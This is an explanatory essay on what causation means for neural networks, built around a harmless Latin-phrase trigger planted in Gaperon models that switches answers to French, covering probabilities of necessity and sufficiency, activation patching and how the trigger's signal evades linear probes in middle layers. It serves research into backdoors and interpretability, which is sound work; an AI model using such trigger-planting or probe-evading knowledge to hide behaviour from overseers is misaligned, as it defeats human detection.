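# What counts as the cause when a small input changes a neural network's behaviour

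## What does it mean to say that an input caused a model's output?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on data sets the numbers, called weights, that govern those steps. A small change can completely alter the output, whether it is a few extra words in a request, a slight shift in the pixels of a picture, or one altered number in the middle of the computation. Researchers usually describe such cases in causal language, saying that a phrase "caused" the answer or that a component "controls" the behaviour. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail what such statements commit a speaker to, and most of that work applies to neural networks.

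Suppose developers train a language model partly on examples in which an English request contains a certain three-word Latin phrase and the answer is in French. After training, the model answers English requests in French if they contain the phrase and in English otherwise. Researchers call such a phrase a trigger, meaning a short input that a model has learned in training to respond to with a particular change in behaviour. Someone types a long question about gardening, adds the three words, and gets a page of French. Did the three words cause the model to answer in French?

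### From prompt to text

A language model is a neural network that continues a given text, called the prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own integer in a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The values computed along the way are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this computation as a recursion, with $a^{(0)} = x$ for the input and $a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ for layer $l$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

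The network's final layer produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so that a token with logit $z_i$ gets probability $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

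Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, separates two processes in generating each token. The network deterministically computes a distribution over next tokens, and a sampling routine then picks one at random from that distribution. At temperature zero, the routine always takes the token with the highest score, so the model behaves, at least approximately, as a mathematical function that gives the same answer to the same prompt.

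The computation can be drawn as a causal graph, with a dot for every number and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first number enters the calculation of the second. This causal graph is unusually good because the program code specifies every arrow. An epidemiologist who draws a graph of diet, exercise and heart disease has to assume which arrows are missing, and *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives a three-variable example in which no data could confirm or refute the assumptions. Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can also read each value during a run, or overwrite it and let the rest of the computation proceed.

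A complete graph of a model's computation still leaves much unexplained. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the low-level details of such models as "known, but opaque". Every multiplication is recorded, but nobody can tell from the record what a given multiplication is for. Outsiders who use a commercial model over the internet also have limited access. They can usually set the prompt and a few options such as the temperature, but they can't access the activations.

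### Intervention

Being able to overwrite values matters because observing them doesn't reliably reveal causes. A barometer's reading predicts storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure drives both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to introduce interventions, which are "surgical" changes to one variable that can affect a second variable only through the first.

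Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to formalise the idea, represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form $X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$, where $Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ in the model and $U_i$ for everything left out. To intervene on $X_i$, written $do(X_i = x_i)$, is to replace its equation with $X_i = x_i$ and leave all the other equations unchanged. In most sciences it is a substantial assumption that one equation can be replaced without disturbing the rest, but in a neural network this holds by construction, because each step of the program runs on whatever numbers it receives.

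In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward stated conditions that an intervention on $X$ must meet to show whether $X$ causes $Y$. In the Latin phrase example, $X$ is whether the phrase is present and $Y$ is the language of the answer.

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of $X$. The experimenter decides whether the phrase is in the prompt, whatever the user would have typed.
2. The intervention does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. This condition is easy to violate with text. Inserting three words also lengthens the prompt and moves every later word to a new position, so a careful experimenter inserts three unrelated words into a matching set of prompts and checks that those answers stay in English.
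3. Nothing that influences $Y$ by another route also brings about the intervention. An experimenter who added the phrase only to questions about Paris would break this rule.
4. The other causes of $Y$ keep their values. The weights, the rest of the prompt and the temperature stay as they were.

The items in the fourth condition are the background conditions of a causal claim, and the size of an effect depends on them. Following Woodward, the encyclopedia entry defines the effect of changing $X$ from $x'$ to $x$ in background $B$ as $Y_{do(x),B} - Y_{do(x'),B}$. When chance is involved, the effect is the difference between two averages.

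The same definition covers interventions inside the network. An experimenter can take the activations from one input and swap them in while the model processes another, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an interchange intervention. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, often infer what a component does by changing it and observing what happens to the model's behaviour.

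### Counterfactual dependence

The interventionist idea builds on an older one. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a 1748 chapter reprinted by Standard Ebooks, David Hume first defined a cause by regularity, as an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first is followed by something similar to the second. He then added, as if restating the definition, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This is a different claim, because it concerns what would have happened in circumstances that never arose rather than what always happens.

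Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, built a theory on the second definition. A cause makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. For two distinct events $c$ and $e$, $e$ depends causally on $c$ when $e$ would occur if $c$ occurred and would not occur if $c$ did not. If both events happened, the first condition is automatically true, so only the second needs checking. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not always necessary, because a backup cause could have produced the same effect.

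Lewis judges what would have happened by asking which possible worlds most resemble the actual one, and he concedes that this leaves some vagueness in causal claims. Most of that vagueness disappears for a language model, since the nearest alternative to a run is another run with one thing changed. A little remains because "without the Latin phrase" could mean that the phrase's three words are deleted, replaced with three other Latin words, or translated into English. If the answers to the three resulting prompts differ, then "the answer would have been in English without the phrase" has no single truth value until someone says which change they mean.

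Lewis's and Woodward's conditionals also differ in a way that matters for triggers. Suppose the trigger was present in a run, the answer was in French, and someone says of that run, "if the prompt contained three words of Latin, the answer would be in French". On Lewis's rules the statement is true, because both halves are true in the actual world and no world is closer to the actual world than itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interventionist reading requires the second half to be true under every intervention that makes the first half true. The statement is false on that reading, because most three-word Latin phrases leave the answer in English. The interventionist verdict is more useful here, since someone who believed the statement and typed a different Latin phrase would probably get an answer in English.

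Lewis also requires a cause and its effect to be distinct events, so the first word of an answer does not cause the whole answer. The answer's first word was French, and if it had not been, the answer would not have been entirely French, but that dependence holds because the word is part of the answer. The first word can be a cause of the later words, because the model computes them from a text that includes it.

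### One run or many

Philosophers call "the phrase caused this answer" a token or singular claim, and "the phrase causes French output" a type or general claim. "Single-run" is a safer term than "token" here, because "token" also means a piece of text that a model processes. Lewis confined his theory to particular cases, and he noted that general causal sentences are ambiguous in ways that have little to do with causation. On his readings, the general claim about the trigger could mean that the phrase caused French output at least once, that every case of French output had the phrase as a cause, or that every occurrence of the phrase causes French output. The first reading is true as soon as the trigger has worked once. The second is false of any model that also answers French questions in French. The third is what someone who plants a trigger hopes for, but it is false if the phrase does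 nothing on even one prompt.

In practice researchers report an average, which is weaker than the third reading. Joshi and colleagues describe the typical result as the effect of an edit on some measure of behaviour, such as the average change in token probabilities, over a set of prompts. An average can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a phrase turned a tenth of English answers into French and a tenth of French answers into English. Over a set of prompts that would otherwise get equal numbers of English and French answers, the average change in the amount of French would be zero, even though the phrase had changed the language of one answer in ten.

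### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The questions in the table are about the Latin phrase.

| Level | Question | Notation | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | In stored conversations, are answers more often French when the prompt contains the phrase? | $P(y \mid x)$ | Records of use |
| Intervention | If an experimenter adds the phrase to randomly chosen English prompts, how often is the answer French? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | An experiment |
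| Counterfactual | This prompt contained the phrase and the answer was French. Would it have been French without the phrase? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | A re-run under the same conditions, or a model of the mechanism |

Evidence from a lower level does not settle a question at a higher one. Stored conversations might show a strong association only because most people who know the phrase are French speakers who write their prompts in French. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability research often makes this mistake, describing evidence from one level in terms that belong to the next. In their example, a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from those activations, but not whether changing them would have any effect.

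Beckers proves that, for questions about a language model's prompt as a whole, the three levels give the same numbers. The prompt is the only input, so no hidden factor can influence both it and the answer, and observing a prompt is as good as setting it. The stored conversations still can't replace an experiment that sets the phrase, because the phrase is only part of a prompt and the rest of the prompt can be the hidden factor.

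Neural networks differ most from patients at the third level. Pearl observes that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the people who received the drug to see how they would have fared without it. With a model at temperature zero, an experimenter can very nearly do this by deleting the phrase, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, and hold that counterfactual claims about a model's internals remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution is reasonable when the candidate cause is something like "the model's representation of French", since an experimenter first has to know which numbers make up that representation, but it applies much less to a phrase that an experimenter can delete.

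Random sampling makes the question harder. Suppose that at some positive temperature the phrase is a weak trigger, and a certain prompt gets a French answer 60% of the time with the phrase and 40% without it. One run with the phrase came out in French. Would it have been in English without the phrase? Beckers would run the model on the altered prompt, which gives English with probability 0.6. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, whose method he criticises, instead reuse the random draw from the original run, so their answer depends on how the sampling works. Perhaps 40% of draws give French either way, 20% give French only with the phrase, and 40% never give French. The probability of English is then 0.2/0.6, or one third. Or perhaps 60% of draws give French only with the phrase and the other 40% only without it, and the probability is 1. Both arrangements fit the observed frequencies.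 Beckers constructs a pair of cases in which the two answers are 0 and 1.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the trigger. If the model outputs French 99% of the time with the phrase and 1% without it, all of these methods give a probability between roughly 99% and 100%. For a weak trigger, it is safer to say only that the phrase raised the chance of French, for example from 40% to 60%, and to make no causal claim about the single run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that Lewis later relaxed his definition for chancy events, requiring only that the chance of the effect would have been *much* lower without the cause. This doesn't settle the weak case, because whether 40% is much lower than 60% is a matter of taste.

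### A toy model

A model with four yes-or-no variables is enough to make these ideas exact. Let $T$ be 1 if the trigger is in the prompt, $R$ be 1 if training has built in the French response, and $O$ be 1 if there is some other reason to answer in French, such as a prompt written in French. The output $F$ is French when

$$F = (T \text{ AND } R) \text{ OR } O.$$

In the first setting, a trained model receives an English prompt that contains the phrase: $T=1$, $R=1$, $O=0$. The first bracket is true, so $F=1$ and the answer is in French. Now set $T$ to 0 and leave $R$ and $O$ alone. The bracket becomes false, $O$ is still 0, and the answer is in English. The French answer depended on the phrase, so the phrase was a cause of it. (It was not the only one. Setting $R$ to 0 would also have produced English.)

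In the second setting, a model that never went through the special training receives a French prompt that also contains the phrase, so $T=1$, $R=0$ and $O=1$. The bracket is false, but $O$ makes $F=1$, and the answer is again in French. Setting $O$ to 0 would make the answer English, so the French prompt was a cause. The phrase was not, because setting $T$ to 0 would change nothing.

Someone who saw only the phrase and the answer could not tell these settings apart, because $T=1$ and $F=1$ in both, but the intervention distinguishes them. The effect of the phrase, meaning $F$ with $T$ set to 1 minus $F$ with $T$ set to 0, is $R(1-O)$. It equals 1 when the response is trained in and no other reason for French is present, and 0 otherwise. When $R=1$ and $O=1$, there are two sufficient reasons for French at once, and the simple test may wrongly rule out the phrase as a cause.

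The toy model leaves out chance, degrees of Frenchness, and the thousands of internal steps between prompt and answer. It is a high-level description of what the network does, and for a real network someone would have to check whether it is accurate.

### Small causes and large effects

Three words of Latin seem too small a cause for a whole page of French. Everyday experience leads us to expect large effects to have large causes. A harder push moves a cart further, and more heat boils water sooner. An explanation that traces a total change of behaviour to three words can therefore feel incomplete, as though the real cause must be something bigger.

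None of the accounts above supports this expectation. Hume's two definitions do not mention size. Lewis's conditionals concern whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and he set aside the question of which cause deserves to be called "the" cause, saying he wanted a "broad and nondiscriminatory" concept. The interventionist definition takes the difference between two outcomes and places no limit on its size. Even in the simple linear equation $Y = aX + U$, a change of $dx$ in $X$ produces a change of $a\,dx$ in $Y$, and $a$ can be arbitrarily large. In non-linear systems, including neural networks, the ratio between the two changes also varies with background conditions. The rival tradition that ties causation to a physical process carrying energy or momentum from cause to effect requires a continuous connection between the two, but does not require them to match in size.

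A small difference between inputs can make the cause of a change in output easier to find. Beckers describes a kind of explanation, common in work on explainable AI, that involves finding an input very similar to the actual one but with a very different output. The smaller the difference between the two inputs, the fewer the factors that could be responsible. If two prompts differ in three words and the answers are in different languages, only those three words in the prompt could explain the difference.

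Whether an effect seems out of proportion to the change in input also depends on how one measures that change. The obvious measure for text is the number of characters changed, so adding twenty characters to a prompt of two thousand is a 1% change. One can instead compare activations inside the network, by taking the list of numbers at a chosen layer and position in each run and computing the distance between the two lists. A small edit to the text may be a large change by this measure.

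At the output, one can measure the change in a logit. Suppose the most likely English first word of an answer has a logit of 10.0, the most likely French one has a logit of 9.9, and an edit raises the French logit to 10.1. At temperature 1, if we consider only these two words, the probability of the French word rises from 47.5% to 52.5%. At temperature zero, the same edit changes the first word from English to French every time. The logit changes by 0.2 in both cases, so whether the change counts as small depends on the sampling temperature.

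Changes in behaviour are even harder to measure, because behaviour has no natural unit. Switching from English to French changes the language completely, but it may not change the content if the French page gives the same advice about roses that the English page would have given.

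## When is a small input sufficient for a change, and when is it necessary?

Saying that the Latin phrase causes French answers may mean that adding the phrase to an English prompt is sufficient to produce a French answer. It may also mean that the phrase is necessary, so that the answer would have been in English without it. A good trigger meets both conditions, but a phrase can meet one without the other. For example, a phrase that switches only one prompt in ten is rarely sufficient, but it is necessary in the cases where it works, because those answers would otherwise have been in English.

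### Two probabilities

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, turn each claim into a probability. Write $x$ for "the phrase is present", $x'$ for "the phrase is absent", $y$ for a French answer and $y'$ for an English one. Let $Y_x$ stand for the answer the model would give if an experimenter put the phrase in, and $Y_{x'}$ for the answer it would give if the experimenter left it out. Then

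$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y)$$
$$PS = P(Y_x = y \mid x', y')$$
$$PNS = P(Y_x = y,\; Y_{x'} = y')$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a run with the phrase and a French answer would have produced English without the phrase. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a run with neither the phrase nor a French answer would have produced French if the phrase had been added. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, across all prompts, that a prompt gets French with the phrase and English without it.

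Tian and Pearl connect PN with lawsuits and epidemiology, where the question is whether an exposure caused a disease someone already has. They connect PS with policy, where the question is what an exposure would do to healthy people. A developer needs PN to investigate one strange French answer and PS to assess what a planted phrase could do to ordinary prompts.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 prompts twice each at temperature zero, once with the phrase and once without it, and gets these invented results.

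| Number of prompts | Answer without the phrase | Answer with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | English | French |
| 2 | French | French |
| 1 | English | English |

Without the phrase, the model answers 98 of the 100 prompts in English. Adding the phrase switches 97 of those to French, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 97/98, or about 99.0%. With the phrase, the model answers 99 prompts in French. Removing it switches 97 of those to English, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 97/99, or about 98.0%. The probability that the phrase is both necessary and sufficient (PNS) is 97/100, or 97%. PN is below 100% because two prompts get French answers even without the phrase, and PS is below 100% because one prompt gets an English answer even with it.

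PN and PS can change a lot with a different set of prompts, even if the network and the phrase stay the same. If 60 prompts switch and the other 40 are in French to begin with, PS is 60/60 and PN is only 60/100. If a phrase switches only 10 of 100 English prompts, PN is 10/10 and PS is 10/100. PN and PS therefore describe a phrase together with a set of prompts, and are hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

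*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, builds this dependence into its definitions. The user first chooses a "context", a probability distribution over inputs. A factor's sufficiency is then the share of inputs with the factor that get the output, and its necessity is the share of inputs with the output that have the factor. Watson and colleagues liken these measures to a classifier's precision and recall. In the 200 runs above, 99 of the 100 runs with the phrase are French, so the phrase's sufficiency is 99.0%. Of the 101 French runs, 99 contain the phrase, so its necessity is 98.0%.

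These figures agree with Pearl's to one decimal place, but only because the phrase causes nearly all the French output in this example. If a phrase has no effect and 99 of 100 prompts get French regardless, then 99% of the runs with the phrase are French, so the precision-like measure is 99%. Pearl's PS is zero, because adding the phrase to the one prompt that got English changes nothing. The two measures agree if the context contains only prompts that got English without the phrase, and the experimenter then adds it. The ineffective phrase then scores 0 and the working trigger scores 97/98. Watson and colleagues allow for this choice of context, since they treat the causal reading as a special case of their framework.

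They also warn against applying to causes the rule from logic that $x$ is necessary for $y$ exactly when $y$ is sufficient for $x$. If a model never wrote French without the phrase, a French answer would be sufficient evidence that the phrase was in the prompt, but it would not have caused the phrase to be there.

### Running the same prompt twice

For patients, even a perfect randomised trial leaves PN and PS partly open, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. Tian and Pearl work out how much a trial can settle. If nothing influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare, then

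$$\max[0,\, P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')] \;\le\; PNS \;\le\; \min[P(y \mid x),\, P(y' \mid x')]$$

Dividing all three parts by $P(y \mid x)$ gives the limits for PN, and dividing them by $P(y' \mid x')$ gives the limits for PS. Suppose an experimenter adds the phrase to one of two similar batches of prompts, and gets 99% French with the phrase and 2% without it. PN then lies between 98.0% and 99.0%, and PS between 99.0% and 100%. For the earlier weak trigger, with 60% and 40%, PN and PS each lie between one third and 1.

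The uncertainty comes from prompts on which the phrase might work backwards, turning French into English. If there are no such prompts, an assumption called monotonicity, PN and PS equal their lower limits. The lower limit for PN also equals $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the relative risk $P(y \mid x)/P(y \mid x')$. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. When there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half.

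A neural network at temperature zero needs none of these methods, because an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the phrase. The weights don't change between runs, and the network keeps no memory of the first run that could affect the second. Tian and Pearl say that nobody can ever observe the joint event described by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). That is true for patients, but an experimenter can observe it in a network by comparing the two runs. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) become simple counts. The experimenter can also count the prompts on which adding the phrase prevents the behaviour, instead of assuming there are none.

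With random sampling, a run with the phrase and a run without it also differ in their random draws, so comparing them doesn't isolate the phrase's effect. Sampling each prompt many times shows how often the behaviour occurs with and without the phrase, but these two frequencies only put bounds on the probability that the phrase was necessary or sufficient.

The alternative, as before, is to reuse the original run's random numbers, which requires a record of them. One way to sample a token is to add a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) points out that this is mathematically equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities, and that software can store the random numbers. For an educational application, it changes the target score in a prompt that asks for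 student writing, then reuses the stored numbers so that the new text stays close to the old one. For runs where nobody stored the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) derives a method for drawing ones that would have produced the observed text.

For the weak trigger, we can work out the PN that replayed Gumbel noise gives if we assume that the model chooses only between a French first word and an English one. The model picks French when its lead in the logits plus the difference between the two random numbers is positive. The phrase increases that lead, so every draw that gives French without the phrase also gives French with it. PN is therefore 0.2/0.6, or one third, the lowest value that the frequencies permit. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) relies on a general form of this property, counterfactual stability,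 under which the sampler keeps the original token unless another token has become more likely relative to it. This seems a sensible way to settle a question that the probabilities leave open, but it is a choice about the sampler. Measuring PN and PS at temperature zero avoids that choice.

### Restoring and corrupting activations

The same two questions arise inside the network. In a transformer, the type of language model discussed here, each token has its own position, and each position has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads update this list with information from earlier positions, and a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then updates it again, working on each position separately.

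To find out which of these components matter, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. Both start from a "clean" run that shows the behaviour and a "corrupted" run that doesn't. (For a trigger the names are confusing, because the clean prompt is the one that contains the trigger.)

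- In *denoising*, the experimenter saves the activations of the clean run, starts the corrupted run, and overwrites one component's activation with its saved clean value. If the answer turns French, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- In *noising*, the experimenter saves the activations of the corrupted run and copies one of them into the clean run. If the French disappears, the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

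A patching result depends on the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the other prompt is about the Louvre, patching picks out components that deal with the landmark, and if it is the same sentence in Italian, patching picks out components that deal with the language. For the Latin trigger, a corrupted prompt with three other Latin words picks out components that recognise this particular phrase, whereas one with three English words also picks out components that respond to Latin in general.

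Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising are not symmetric, and use two small circuits to show why. In both, component C takes its input from A and B and drives the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupt A in the clean run (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A = 1, B = 0, so C = 0. Nothing happens. | A = 0, B = 1, so C = 0. The behaviour disappears. |
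| C = A OR B | A = 1, B = 0, so C = 1. The behaviour returns. | A = 0, B = 1, so C = 1. Nothing happens. |

Denoising alone will miss A and B in the AND circuit, since restoring either one leaves the other corrupted, while noising alone will miss them in the OR circuit, since either one is enough to produce the output. Networks contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like part of an AND gate, and a backup component that can take over from another behaves like part of an OR gate.

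A denoising result can also look more impressive than it is. In another invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient, but it is sufficient only because its clean activation already contains the result of everything that happened upstream. In the extreme case, copying over the whole output of the last layer would restore any behaviour, and the experimenter would learn nothing from it.

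*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score answers, uses the labels without this qualification. It lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency, and recommends denoising for finding "which components alone flip the call". "Alone" is too strong when the patched activation includes the results of computation in all the earlier layers.

Effects in real networks also come in degrees, so the choice of measure matters. If an experimenter counts only answers that change language, a component that moves the model halfway to French will seem irrelevant, and whichever component happens to move it past the threshold will seem responsible for the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly prefer logit difference, which registers partial effects. But a patch that merely damages the model may lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like a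 partial restoration of the right one.

### The Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B

The Latin phrase is a real trigger that the developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models introduced in *Gaperon* (2025), planted during training as a harmless object of study, along with a similar phrase for German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the Latin phrase's effect through the version with 8 billion weights. The model's software splits each of the phrase's three words into three tokens, so the trigger is nine tokens long.

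The phrase switched the output to French 98.9% of the time in its original word order, and between 96.2% and 96.6% of the time in four of the other five orders. Only the complete reversal did clearly worse, at 69.8%. The original order is therefore not necessary for the switch, and even the reversed phrase is sufficient on most prompts. The order of tokens within words matters far more. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger on the same measure.

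The success rate includes prompts that would have got French output anyway, so it differs from the probability of sufficiency (PS), though the difference hardly matters here. If 5% of the prompts would have got French output without the phrase, a success rate of 98.9% would imply a PS of at least 98.8% and a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 94.9%.

PN depends more on what "without the phrase" means. If it means "with the nine tokens shuffled", the totals of 98% and 12% put PN between 88% and 90%, because some shuffled versions still favour French. Formal definitions don't always settle which meaning to use. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard definition on which an event is necessary if at least one alternative to it would have changed the outcome. Chuck and colleagues object that definitions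 of this sort count far too many things as causes. When a robot pushes a block across a table, every distant object in the room counts as a cause of the block's movement, since somebody could have put that object in the way. Similarly, "roses" in a gardening question would count as necessary for an English answer, because replacing it with "roses, and answer in German" changes the language. They suggest a graded version, α-necessity, which requires a change in the candidate to alter the outcome in at least a share α of cases. An experimenter can apply the same idea to a phrase by trying many replacements and reporting how many bring English back.

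In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models of three sizes. For each language, they made ten fake Latin triggers to replace the real one, each with the same number of tokens divided among the words in the same way. A difference in effect between the real trigger and the fakes therefore can't come from the length of the phrase or the mere presence of Latin.

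### How the signal travels

For work inside the network, Kulumba and colleagues needed a continuous measure. They took a set of typically French tokens and a set of typically English ones, and subtracted the average English logit from the average French logit at the last position of the prompt. The median of this logit difference, $LD$, over 100 prompts was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. To corrupt a run, they replaced the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens with random noise, which brought the median to about −0.9. They then restored one component at a time from the clean run and computed

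$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

On this scale, 0% means the patch had no effect and 100% means it restored the full effect of the trigger. With the medians above, the full effect is 6.4, so a patch with 62% recovery would move the logit difference from −0.9 to about +3.1, which clearly favours French. A patch with 3% recovery would move it to about −0.7, which still favours English.

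Kulumba and colleagues describe three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 (numbered from 0), attention heads gather information about the nine tokens into the last position of the prompt, where the trigger also ends. Among the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the largest individual effect was only 2–3% recovery, and the top ten together accounted for roughly 20–25%. When the researchers repeated the test with shuffled tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero, so even the small effects reflect the trigger itself.

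A head with a recovery of 3% may still be necessary. The figures come from denoising, and the early heads may well form something like an AND gate. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads put together different words, and that the switch needs all three words. If so, restoring the head for one word while the other two remain corrupted would have little effect, even if the intact trigger relied heavily on that head. Testing whether each head is necessary would require corrupting the heads one at a time in a clean run.

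From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal sits in the last position, and no single MLP adds to it. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French text from English using the activations at a given layer. The probes confidently classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, and changed to French only at the very end. Yet corrupting the last position at any of these layers removed the switch, so the trigger's signal was present throughout.

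Joshi and colleagues warn that information a probe can decode may have no effect on the output. The Gaperon result is the reverse case, in which a signal affects the output but a probe can't decode it. A developer who searched the middle layers for signs of French would conclude that nothing unusual was happening. Kulumba and colleagues also claim that the signal travels at right angles to the model's own French–English direction. The evidence for this is thinner, because they found that the French–English direction is well defined only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the probes fail, there is no stable axis for the signal to be at right angles to. The failure of the probes doesn't depend on this claim.

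The MLP in the last layer turns the hidden signal into high logits for French words. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run gave 62% recovery, give or take 8 points. Restoring the attention at layer 17 gave the next largest recovery, 22%, but this varied a great deal between prompts, and follow-up tests did not establish the role of that attention. The 62% is again a sufficiency score, measuring how far the last MLP's clean output, which reflects all the earlier stages, moves a corrupted run towards French. It does not show how much French would remain if one corrupted this MLP in a clean run.

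How sufficient a restored activation appears also depends on the choice of corruption. Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of random noise. In the later layers, the recovery figures agreed to within about 3 percentage points, but at layer 3, restoring the last position gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with English words. They suggest that the heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the trigger's other positions, and that noise there leaves them with nothing usable.

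### How much has to stay fixed

Calling an input "sufficient, given the background" does not specify how much of the background may change. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency, each with one version for a single actual context and another for all contexts.

A cause is *weakly* sufficient if setting it produces the effect while everything else runs as usual. The Latin phrase is weakly sufficient on any single prompt where it produces French, but not in all contexts, because it sometimes fails.

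A cause is *directly* sufficient if it produces the effect whatever values all the other variables take. The phrase is far from directly sufficient, because an experimenter can leave it in the prompt and still get rid of the French by overwriting the activations at the last position halfway through the network. Only something immediately before the output could be directly sufficient. At temperature zero, for example, a French word having the highest logit is directly sufficient for the choice of that word.

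*Strong* sufficiency lies in between. It requires a route from cause to effect on which the cause fixes every step, whatever happens off the route. Researchers claim roughly this when they say that a particular circuit carries the trigger's effect, and they can test the claim by disturbing things off the proposed route. Kulumba and colleagues did this for the late layers and found that, from layer 28 onward, corrupting the first eight trigger positions, singly or together, had almost no effect, whereas corrupting the ninth and last removed the switch. This supports a route through the last position but doesn't prove strong sufficiency, which would have to hold for every possible value at the other positions, not only the corrupted values they tried.

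### Necessary for French, and for much else

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the last position was necessary by taking a clean run and replacing the residual stream there, at one layer, with its corrupted counterpart. They report the result as mitigation, which is 100% minus recovery, so 100% means the trigger's effect is gone. Mitigation was around 95% when the corruption used English words and exceeded 100% at every layer when it used random noise, meaning the patched runs were even further from French than the corrupted baseline. No other position carried the trigger's effect in place of the last one.

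The model computes its next token from the last position, whatever the prompt. Everything it has computed about the question, including its topic, its grammar and the tone of the answer, has to reach that position to influence the next word. Corrupting the last position therefore disrupts all of this information along with the switch to French. The result doesn't show that the trigger is located there, or that a developer could disable it there without affecting the rest of the answer.

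The model's outputs support this. Kulumba and colleagues read samples of the text it produced under noise corruption, and in 6 of 10 test cases they found repeated characters, code fragments or scraps of web-page markup instead of coherent English. They add that corrupting the last trigger position can produce nonsense whichever method one uses. They did not measure on a large scale how much ability the model loses, so the extent of the loss is unknown.

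A component can thus be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it, and a noising experiment that measures only that behaviour can't show whether the component is specific. One would expect a mitigation score near 100% from either a component dedicated to switching the model to French or one that the model needs to write any text.

Lasnier and colleagues looked for a more selective location among the attention heads. They patched each head from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and ranked each model's heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct continuation in French or German. They then made a second ranking without triggers, by comparing prompts that opened in the target language with prompts that opened in English. They compared the top ten heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists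 by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. They calculate an expected index below 0.01 for lists drawn at random.

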